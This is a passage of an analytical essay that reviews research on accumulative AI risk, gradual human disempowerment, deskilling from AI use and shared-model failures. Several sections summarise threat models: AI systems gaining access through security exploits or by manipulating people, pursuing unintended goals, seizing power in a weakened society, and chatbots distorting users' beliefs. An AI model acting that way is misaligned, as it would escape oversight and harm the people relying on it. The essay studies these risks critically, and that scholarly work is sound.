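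Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses the banking system before a financial crisis to explain why society might not react. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules until the whole system was fragile. She adds that the precautionary principle, under which governments should avoid policies with a high enough chance of very serious harm, may not help. Each new AI system adds very little risk and brings clear benefits, so a regulator who applies the principle to one system at a time would allow each of them, much like the self-torturer. Applying the principle to all the systems together would probably lead to caution, but the principle doesn't specify whether to assess them separately or together.

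Vredenburgh's explanation works best when the damage is hidden. It fits the banks, which looked healthy, better than the world of 2040, with its mass surveillance, constant cyberattacks and extreme inequality. Worse background harms make it easier to believe that resilience has eroded, but harder to believe that nobody has reacted. Kasirzadeh could answer that the same harms weaken the institutions that would react, but then the argument depends heavily on how those harms interact.

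Bales gives a more specific account of how the harms interact. He argues that some could reduce society's general ability to deal with problems, which would make every other harm worse. Inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Rich people could buy protection from many of the harms and so have less reason to push for action. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what the problems are. Frequent crises could also use up institutions' capacity, as Covid did in the UK's health system.

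Suppose a government can deal with ten serious incidents a month, and cyberattacks and disinformation each cause six. It could cope with either alone, but together they leave two unresolved each month, or 24 after a year. The two harms interact only because they draw on the same capacity to respond. If AI tools let the same officials handle fifteen incidents a month, no backlog forms. Bales accepts that AI could increase governments' capacity, so the interaction premise depends on whether the harms grow faster than the ability to manage them.

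Kasirzadeh does not say where the threshold lies. In a footnote she lists what it would take to set one, including historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring. She leaves its value to other work, along with the dynamic models that would show how the feedbacks interact. Nobody could locate the threshold for the cod either, so that omission is understandable. The bigger gap is that she gives little evidence that a threshold exists, such as a reason to think that the reinforcing feedbacks, for instance between distrust and economic instability, outweigh the balancing ones.

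Banking is a helpful comparison because researchers can identify the feedback. When many banks are short of cash at once, they can't lend to one another, and each failure weakens the rest. But banking systems have recovered from crises, usually with government help, so the comparison supports the idea of a threshold but not of permanent collapse.

The trigger in the scenario is also much larger than the argument needs. Kasirzadeh's definition requires only a stressor event, of no particular size, but the one in the 2040 scenario is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. Such an attack would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show that the earlier decline mattered much. Kasirzadeh describes the attack as the culmination of escalating cyber threats, which makes it partly a product of the decline. Even so, a better test of the hypothesis would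 be to replace the attack with something like the Italian blackout of 2003, which ended within a day, and ask whether markets would still crash and wars still break out. If they would, the lost resilience explains the collapse, but if not, most of the danger comes from the attack, and the best response is probably to protect the grids.

### Would the collapse be permanent?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societal collapse is not the same as an existential catastrophe, since past civilisations have collapsed without causing human extinction or an unrecoverable loss. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. COVID-19 began in one region and quickly disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life around the world, and in her scenario a failure in one sector or region also quickly affects the rest of the world.

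This is a good reply to anyone who treats the recovery of past regional societies as proof that a global one would recover. But the pandemic is evidence that harm can spread rapidly, not that it would be permanent. The world economy shrank in 2020, but in 2021 it was larger than before the pandemic. Some of the connections that spread the virus also helped the recovery, because vaccines developed in a few countries protected people in many others. War comes closest to explaining permanence in her scenario, since it might do enough damage, but then war would be the main existential threat.

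Bales describes three endings that would be easier to sustain. In one, a few people or countries use AI surveillance and autonomous armies to keep power indefinitely. In another, competition pushes organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, which pursue narrow interests or crude targets such as GDP. Anyone who stops using these systems loses out to competitors. In the third, AI systems seize power, which would be easier in a weakened society.

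In each of these endings, something actively keeps humanity in the bad state, which Kasirzadeh's collapse lacks. That makes the risk existential, but it also changes the hypothesis. The first two endings needn't involve a collapse at all, and the third combines her two paths, because the accumulated damage makes a decisive takeover more likely to succeed.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker reading, in which accumulated harm leads to a catastrophe that need not be existential. This reading does not assume that the collapse is unrecoverable. It is better supported, and such a catastrophe would still be a very strong reason to act.

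### Is the hypothesis too complex to use?

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect, so the hypothesis is of little use in assessing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage. Because the hypothesis covers how subsystems affect one another, researchers could use it to decide what to monitor and could refine it with computer simulations. She thinks the paperclip story is elegant but leaves out too much of how AI interacts with society.

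She is right that a risk can be real even if it is hard to model. Her reply doesn't show that the monitoring would work, though. Research on early-warning signals suggests that it would need long, consistent records, which nobody has yet. The hypothesis could also be made to fit any evidence. Its supporters can treat a run of small harms as accumulation, and the absence of collapse as what they would expect before the threshold. To be testable, it has to make a prediction that could turn out false, such as that organisations that rely more on AI will take longer to recover from disruptions.

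Vredenburgh suggests stress tests, which central banks have used since the financial crisis to estimate whether a bank would still have enough capital and cash after a sudden shock. A stress test doesn't require anyone to predict the shock or know exactly where the threshold lies. It does on paper what Dai and colleagues did to their yeast by adding salt. Regulators can add up a bank's losses in money, but no comparable measure covers hospitals, elections and power grids together. Vredenburgh says researchers still have to develop ways of measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

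### Economic pressure and the vulnerable condition

Work on loss of control provides part of the missing explanation for why the steps would continue. Loss of control broadly means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop AI systems. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, argue that society will probably enter a "state of vulnerability". In this state, a highly capable AI system has, or could get for itself, all the abilities and access it needs to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong.

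The argument is mainly economic. An organisation can reduce the danger by limiting where it uses an AI system, what tools the system has and what it may do with them, but these limits also make the system less useful. As AI improves, organisations are more tempted to relax the limits, and a company or country that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. Over time, organisations therefore give AI more authority in sensitive areas, such as military operations or AI research itself. A sufficiently advanced system might also gain access without permission by exploiting security weaknesses or manipulating people.

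A malfunction can then trigger a loss of control. It could be misalignment, in which the system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, or an ordinary fault. Stix and colleagues give an example of an ordinary fault in early language models, which explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of characters. Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could prove in advance that a system would never develop a serious fault while in service. Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from the vulnerable state eventually lead to a loss of control, unless safeguards can hold that off indefinitely.

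This argument fits the boiling-frog model better than the 2040 scenario does, because the trigger can be small and each step is attractive when people take it. Giving an AI system more access usually brings a benefit. Rasmussen similarly described how pressure to be efficient pushes an organisation towards accidents. However, the vulnerability comes from the access that particular AI systems have, so it could arise in an otherwise healthy society.

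Stix and colleagues define the vulnerable state as one in which the trigger is enough, so the claim that it is enough is true by definition. The important question is whether society will reach that state. They consider it implausible that society will avoid it, given the economic and strategic pressures, but they still recommend working to avoid it as the most robust response available today. They give no probabilities.

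The claim that a serious malfunction will "eventually" happen also depends on the yearly risk staying high enough. If the chance is 1% each year, the chance of at least one malfunction in a century is about 63%. If safeguards improve so quickly that this risk halves every year, the total chance never exceeds 2%. Stix and colleagues have some reason to doubt such steady improvement, because the risk changes whenever a system gains new abilities or permissions. Their argument covers damaging failures that people could still contain as well as human extinction, so it isn't evidence that extinction in particular is likely.

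### Social and existential concerns

Kasirzadeh hopes the accumulative hypothesis will bring together researchers who study harms such as unfair decisions and loss of privacy and those who study existential risk. The two groups have often treated their subjects as separate. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak openly about the technology's dangers, told CNN that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not consider hers existentially serious.

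Kasirzadeh suggests two reasons for the split between research on existential risk and research on AI ethics. Existential risk research has mostly analysed single AI agents pursuing a goal, while ethics research uses a broader range of approaches. Many prominent writers on existential risk also hold views such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, and some ethics researchers find these views objectionable or irrelevant. She argues that the separation is a mistake because the harms that ethics researchers study could cause an existential catastrophe.

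Other researchers have adopted the idea. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) uses it to argue that declining shared prosperity and impaired learning could polarise society and eventually lead to catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and counts mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative. This suggests the distinction is useful for organising the subject, but it isn't evidence that the harms would lead to collapse.

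*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* uses "accumulative" differently, for harms that build up through everyday use of AI. It argues that these harms deserve sustained attention just as existential risks do, so they can matter without leading to a collapse. This position is easier to defend, because surveillance and unemployment would be bad even if society could recover from any collapse. Kasirzadeh's link between such harms and collapse gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about them, but that reason rests partly on her weakest premise, that a collapse would be unrecoverable.

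The two groups might also keep different priorities even if they accepted the hypothesis. An algorithm that wrongly cuts off 500 people's benefits could ruin lives while hardly affecting society's resilience, so it would rank low by existential risk. There is a hint of this in the MISTER scenario. Kasirzadeh lists unfair decisions among her six social risks, but the scenario has no separate heading for them, although she mentions discriminatory profiling under rights infringement.

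Measures against one accumulating harm can also make another worse. In the 2040 scenario, governments justify mass surveillance on grounds of national security, which is itself deteriorating. A government that wanted to stop small laboratories from making pathogens would probably have to monitor them more closely. Kasirzadeh proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with monitoring in each sector. This could help officials notice such conflicts, but they would still have to decide how much surveillance to accept for a given gain in security.

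## Gradual loss of human influence to AI

Kasirzadeh's path ends in an obvious collapse, but people could also lose control of their future while the power stays on, the shops stay full and elections take place on schedule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue that ordinary competition could cause this without any AI system trying to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the same case in *Position* that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

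The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described two similar slow failures in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". In one, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing measurable goals, such as fewer reported crimes, and institutions drift away from what people care about, such as being safe. In the other, AI systems that happen to seek influence spread through the economy until a shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, sets off a breakdown that people can't reverse. The second failure, which has a trigger, resembles the accumulative hypothesis, while gradual disempowerment is closer to the first.

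### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the influence people have because institutions need them to do the work. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Companies therefore mostly sell to people who earn their money by working for other companies. If AI does the work, that money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. Competition pushes companies towards AI, as it does in Stix and colleagues' argument. People and companies also invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace, which speeds up the change.

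Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what a government can order, but an automated force might not refuse. Rentier states, which are funded mainly by income such as oil revenue, are a partial precedent. They tend to be less accountable to their citizens than states that depend on taxes.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas need people to hold them and pass them on. An ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems can also create, spread and respond to ideas. The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies'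 models. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

An obvious remedy is to use one institution to correct another. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. But people who used to live on wages would then rely on the state for their income when it no longer needed them. AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Even so, many governments eventually restricted smoking and public attitudes changed, so influence between institutions can also work in people's favour.

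Losing influence might be pleasant for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for people getting richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Absolute disempowerment is worse, because AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival, but permanent relative disempowerment could still be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, since people could no longer decide what to do with their future.

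### Whether the argument needs a threshold

Gradual disempowerment could happen without a trigger or a collapse, so it doesn't satisfy all six claims of the boiling-frog model. It is closer to the fable than the model is, because in the fable the heat itself kills the frog. The accumulative hypothesis is about whether society could survive a shock, whereas gradual disempowerment is about whether people could still change course if they wanted to.

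The argument needs a threshold, or something like one, only to show that people's loss of influence would be permanent, not to show that it would happen or be bad. If people could take back each piece of influence as easily as they gave it up, the decline would be steady and reversible. Kulveit and colleagues treat the location of any such thresholds as an open research question.

There is a reason to expect a threshold, which is that people need influence to win influence back. Let x be the share of influence that people hold, from 0 to 1, and let a be the rate at which competition transfers influence to AI. Suppose that

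dx/dt = x(1 − x) − a

where x(1 − x) is the rate at which people win influence back. It is low when they hold nearly all of it, because there is little to regain, and low when they hold hardly any, because they lack the means. If a is 0.16, people's influence settles at 0.8 and recovers from any loss that leaves them with more than 0.2. If a is 0.24, it settles at 0.6 and they can't recover from below 0.4. Above 0.25 there is no level at which it settles, and it drains away without any shock.

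The threshold disappears if people's power to recover doesn't depend on the influence they still have. If courts and constitutions restored influence at the rate 1 − x, it would settle at 0.76 when a is 0.24 and rise again whenever a fell. The disagreement is about whether courts, elections and other means of correction would weaken along with the rest of human influence, and the equations can't settle it because nobody has measured either rate for a real society.

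Some researchers on existential risk call this kind of self-reinforcing loss a disempowerment spiral. For example, when organised crime takes hold in a city, gangs frighten witnesses and bribe the police, which makes it easier to frighten and bribe more of them. A spiral can damage a society's ability to understand a threat, act against it, or coordinate a response. Cities have recovered from organised crime, but often with help from a national government, and there is no outside government to help humanity as a whole.

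In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a threshold beyond which governments can't feasibly rebuild lost expertise. In this account, visible crises push governments towards the threshold by repeatedly taking staff and money from long-term planning. AI systems end up making the important decisions, even though people still vote. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity reaches the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. The simulations are stylised and the threshold is an assumption, so these figures aren't forecasts.

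### Gradual and sudden replacement

AI could improve smoothly and still replace workers abruptly. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) derives when this would happen in an economic model of competing firms. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, stress that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model separates an agent's competence at tasks from its coordination, which determines how well output holds up as a firm grows.

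If firms do best with a mixture of people and AI, AI replaces people gradually. In one example, AI coordinates almost as well as the best human coordinators, and its competence rises from 3 to 3.4. A mixed firm starts with 4.58 human specialists (the model allows fractions) and steadily cuts them until none are left at a competence of about 3.30.

If firms do best with only people or only AI, replacement is sudden. In the second example, the AI's competence stays at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. Twelve coders and writers keep their jobs in human-only firms until the score reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. A test of a single AI system's skill at tasks would have shown no change.

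The general result depends on a curve that plots the best achievable output per agent against the human share of a firm's workforce. If the curve bulges upwards, mixed firms outcompete the others and employment changes gradually. If it sags in the middle, every firm is all-human or all-AI, and people keep their jobs only while human firms are cheaper. Better coordination can turn an upward bulge into a sag, so jobs could disappear suddenly after years of slow losses.

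This jump has no hysteresis. In the model, when the AI's coordination score is 0.86, an AI-only firm produces about 2% more per agent than a human-only one, so a tax that raised the price of computing by 3% would bring back all twelve jobs. In reality, a closed firm is harder to revive than the model assumes, and people must still have enough political influence to pass the tax. The model gives good reason to expect that steady progress could cause abrupt job losses, but anything that made those losses permanent would have to come from outside the model.

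AI agents still coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40 to 60%. The labour-market studies they review found little effect on total earnings or hours, but a fall of 7.7 to 19% in junior employment in the occupations most exposed to AI. Work and earnings also fell on some online freelance platforms, where people mostly work alone and coordination matters least. That fits the model, but it is weak evidence on whether people are losing political influence.

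### What conversations with a chatbot show

The largest study so far of disempowerment in actual AI use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks at individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm, which Claude models rated from none to severe. For example, a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's view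 of reality, even if the user never acts on the delusion.

Severe potential to distort users' view of reality was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort their value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

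The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, or about 270, they seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are probably too low in one respect, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. They are also imprecise. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level separates moderate from severe. The study covers only one company's chatbot, and because it treats each conversation separately, it can't show whether somebody becomes more dependent over months.

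Sharma and colleagues sampled over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For instance, as models make fewer ordinary mistakes, fewer users complain about them, and troubling conversations become a larger share of rated conversations.

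Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to reduce their control more favourably than average. This matters for the boiling-frog model because it suggests that people may welcome a step that reduces their control. Ratings were much lower where users had visibly acted against their own values, so people do object when they recognise the harm.

None of this measures influence over institutions. Someone with accurate beliefs and authentic values could live under a government that ignores her. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI will probably outcompete people working alone before AI can do the work by itself. If the people in those teams simply pass on the AI's judgments, institutions could drift away from human values while people still hold every job. This hypothesis is about workplaces and can't be tested with consumer chats. More direct evidence would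 come from measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

### Owners, voters and loyal AI

People would still own the companies and hold the votes, so shareholders could live on dividends from AI companies, and a majority of voters could tax those companies for everybody else's benefit. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But they lost it slowly, to other people, while the right to vote was spreading, so the example is better evidence that power can move between groups of people than that humanity as a whole could lose it.

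Most people own few shares, so they would have to rely mainly on their votes for influence. Pensioners and Norway both offer grounds for optimism. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in many democracies although few of them work, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. Neither case is a full test, because these states still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that legal protections are more likely to last if people secure them while the state still needs their cooperation.

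Legal power also gives people less influence if they can't use it well. A minister may have the authority to reject an AI system's advice but be unable to judge it, especially if officials have lost the skill to do the work themselves.

Another objection is that AI could defend human interests. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, every citizen could have an expert to read legislation and negotiate for her. Kulveit and colleagues propose such delegates themselves, but they don't think that making each system loyal to its user is enough. A company's AI can serve the company faithfully while the company replaces its staff and lobbies against regulation. A citizen's delegate would also start with only the citizen's bargaining power, which is small if neither the state nor employers need her.

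Loyal and capable AI advisers could warn people about the trend and help millions of them agree on rules, if the advisers arrive while people still have jobs and bargaining power. They would be much less useful after influence has passed to AI. The argument for expecting permanent disempowerment is therefore weaker if trustworthy AI advice spreads before AI replaces most workers, but nobody knows which will come first. Whether people would act on the advice is a separate political question.

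People can hand decisions to AI without losing influence. In a very good future, AI might make nearly all decisions, and people might be happy with the results. A city that lets AI run its benefits office keeps its influence if it can still change the system's priorities or return the work to its staff. The share of decisions that AI makes is therefore a poor measure of disempowerment unless somebody also checks that people can take those decisions back, preferably by trying it now and then.

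## Dependence on AI and shared models

People can take over a decision from an AI system only if somebody still knows how to make it, and a back-up helps only if it keeps working when the main system fails. AI could weaken both safeguards without any visible failure, as people lose skills and many institutions come to rely on the same few models. Researchers can measure these losses more easily than the resilience of a whole society, by testing people with the AI switched off and counting how often different models make the same mistake.

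### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

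Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The same 19 doctors did both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

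The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it. But Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to work through their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

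Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below the rate before AI was introduced, though that gap could be chance. This result doesn't show whether doctors lost skill either, because a change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without AI, as would a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for. If the doctors did lose skill, many trials have overstated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

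Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

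| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The uncertainty range for experienced doctors includes a modest decline, but not one as large as the Polish decline.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline in Poland may therefore come from a habit that disappears once doctors stop using AI entirely. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since their detection rate didn't rise while they had it, in which case it would have had little effect on their skills.

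Other colonoscopy studies are also fairly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI held steady over the three years after it was introduced, though growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on measures of quality, but it covered only six doctors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that AI had eroded clinicians' skills and found only the Polish study. So AI may well have weakened experienced doctors' performance in Poland, but the evidence doesn't show that the loss lasts.

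### Students who practised with a chatbot

Students who rely on AI may never acquire a skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers reviewed an earlier maths lesson, and the researchers then randomly assigned whole classes to practise with an ordinary chatbot, with an AI tutor or without AI. The students had four of these 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023 and took a test on each topic without help.

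The ordinary chatbot and the AI tutor both used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, but the tutor had instructions designed to protect learning. During practice, the chatbot raised students' grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the test, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The tutor largely avoided this harm.

This is better evidence of causation than the Polish study, because the researchers assigned the classes at random. It also fits the boiling-frog model in one respect, since a teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the class was improving, like Noy-Meir's farmer watching only his animals. But the students took each test soon after practising, so the experiment can't show whether they caught up later.

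Better design seems to prevent much of the damage, but turning AI help into lasting learning is harder. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, gave students AI help with maths exercises and tested them again after a delay. The results were most encouraging when the AI was part of a routine that made students answer several questions in a row correctly, but even then the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

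### A model in which skill collapses

A fifth of a skill is a serious loss but not a collapse. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that gradual losses like these can turn into a collapse once AI becomes good enough. Their model has two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they hand to AI. K is the AI's capability, where 1 is the level of a human expert. The first equation has a learning term and a forgetting term. People learn faster if they already have some skill (H), still have room to improve (1 − H) and do more of the work themselves (1 − D). They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets somebody with no skill start learning again.

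In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate (the δ term). The two equations form a reinforcing feedback loop because delegating reduces skill, and lower skill makes delegating more attractive.

When K is below 1, the model has two stable states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. An unstable point between them moves closer to the skilled state as AI improves and K rises. With the baseline settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, and γ and δ both 0.5), this point is at a skill of 0.77 and a delegation of 0.27 when K is 0.5, and at 0.94 and 0.09 when K is 0.85. At the higher K, people who still have full skill are much easier to tip into dependence, although their performance has not changed.

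Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation and an AI that was unavailable 5% of the time. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90 and 0.05 when K was 0.95. The steepest drop was at a K of about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold.

They name the result after the ecologist Michael Rosenzweig's paradox of enrichment, in which a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both prey and predators. Better AI corresponds to the richer food supply. They also tested the common reply that people will use the time AI saves to get better at something else. In a version with two skills, this raised total skill modestly when AI could do only one, but both skills collapsed when AI could do both.

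### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold at 0.85 depends on random variation. Without it, the skilled state stays stable until K reaches 1, as the researchers acknowledge in their main text, although they claim in their supplement that the versions with and without random variation both have a threshold near 0.85. They attribute the lower figure to random fluctuations that push people over the dividing line between the two states, which is noise-induced tipping.

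That explanation leaves out where the simulated people start. They begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is better than they are from the first step. If the equations run from that point with the baseline settings and no random variation, skill is still lost when K is 0.85, and also when K is 0.80. If people instead begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2%, they return to full skill. The figure of 0.85 therefore depends at least partly on a starting point the researchers chose. It may also depend on the range of tasks the AI can do. The researchers call this scope and say it lowers the threshold, but it does not appear in either published equation.

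The claim that lost skill is practically irreversible has a similar weakness. According to the supplement, people with no skill would need about 2,000 time units without AI to get back to 0.5, but solving the first equation with no delegation gives about 92. Learning is very slow at first but speeds up as skill returns. Losing the skill takes about as long, since people who delegate everything fall from full skill to 5% of it in about 100 time units. In the model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating while AI is available and better than they are. This dependence could still be hard to escape, even though people could relearn the skill without AI.

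### How well the evidence supports the model

The researchers fitted the model to four fields, including colonoscopy and the Turkish maths experiment. For each, they calculated the rate of forgetting that would produce one measured decline. For colonoscopy, a relative decline of 21% over 12 weeks gives a β of 0.02 a week. Each fit adjusts one unknown to match one number, so it can't fail. The fits also assume a constant level of delegation, which removes the feedback that produces the threshold.

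Some of the estimated declines are also rough. The aviation figure comes from a study in which 38% of pilots failed simulator tasks after years of autopilot use. Park and colleagues treat this failure rate as a 38% loss of skill.

Their larger test uses maths scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model explains 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. But the researchers had no data on AI use for those years, so they used the spread of the internet instead. Many other things changed in schools during that time, and the researchers say the fit does not establish a cause.

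The comparison with rival models also looks too generous to the main model. Each country needs a starting score, which the simpler models have to estimate as extra parameters. The main model's three parameters don't include starting scores, so it apparently takes them from the data without a penalty.

The prediction about AI itself is easier to check. Park and colleagues measure K as the average ratio of an AI model's scores to those of human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. On this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 using a lower estimate of its bar exam performance. GPT-4o was at 0.94 by May 2024. If their threshold is correct, the collapse should have begun years ago.

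How visible a collapse should be depends on the skill. Somebody who delegated everything would lose half of their skill in about 35 weeks at the rate fitted to colonoscopy, but in 29 years at the rate fitted to aviation. Benchmarks also overstate how well AI does real work, as the researchers note, and few professionals delegate everything. So the lack of a visible collapse doesn't refute the model, but it does count against a threshold of 0.85 on this measure. The researchers fairly describe the threshold as a hypothesis that long-term studies still have to test.

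Their most practical proposal is that people should do 20% of their tasks without AI. In the simulation with K at 0.9, this raised final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. In the introduction, they describe such a rule as preserving most of people's capability, but 0.305 is well under half of the 0.8 people started with. Practising 40% of the time raised final skill to 0.528. The advice to keep practising is sensible, and the US aviation regulator already recommends more manual flying, but the model doesn't justify choosing 20% over some other share.

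People in the simulation also kept more skill when the AI broke down more often, because each breakdown forced them to practise. Skill ended at 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI and at 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time. Users of an AI service that almost never fails may therefore be the least prepared when it does.

### Many institutions, few models

The harm done that day also depends on how many institutions are affected at once. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes a market dominated by a few of the most advanced models and datasets. When hospitals, banks and ministries build on the same models, they have a common cause of failure, like the four tank barriers with a single supplier.

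Suppose 100 banks each use an AI model to judge loans, and each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw in any year. On average one bank a year gets into trouble, whether the banks use separate models or share one. But with a shared model nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100, so it has the better record until the year when all 100 banks make bad loans at once.

This can happen even if every bank reasonably chooses the most accurate model available. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that competing employers can make worse hires overall if they all adopt the same screening algorithm, even when it is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement. The loss comes from all of them making the same mistakes about the same applicants.

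Using models from different suppliers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. If an organisation used one model to check another and looked closer only when they disagreed, it would catch 40% of the cases where both were wrong, instead of 67%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

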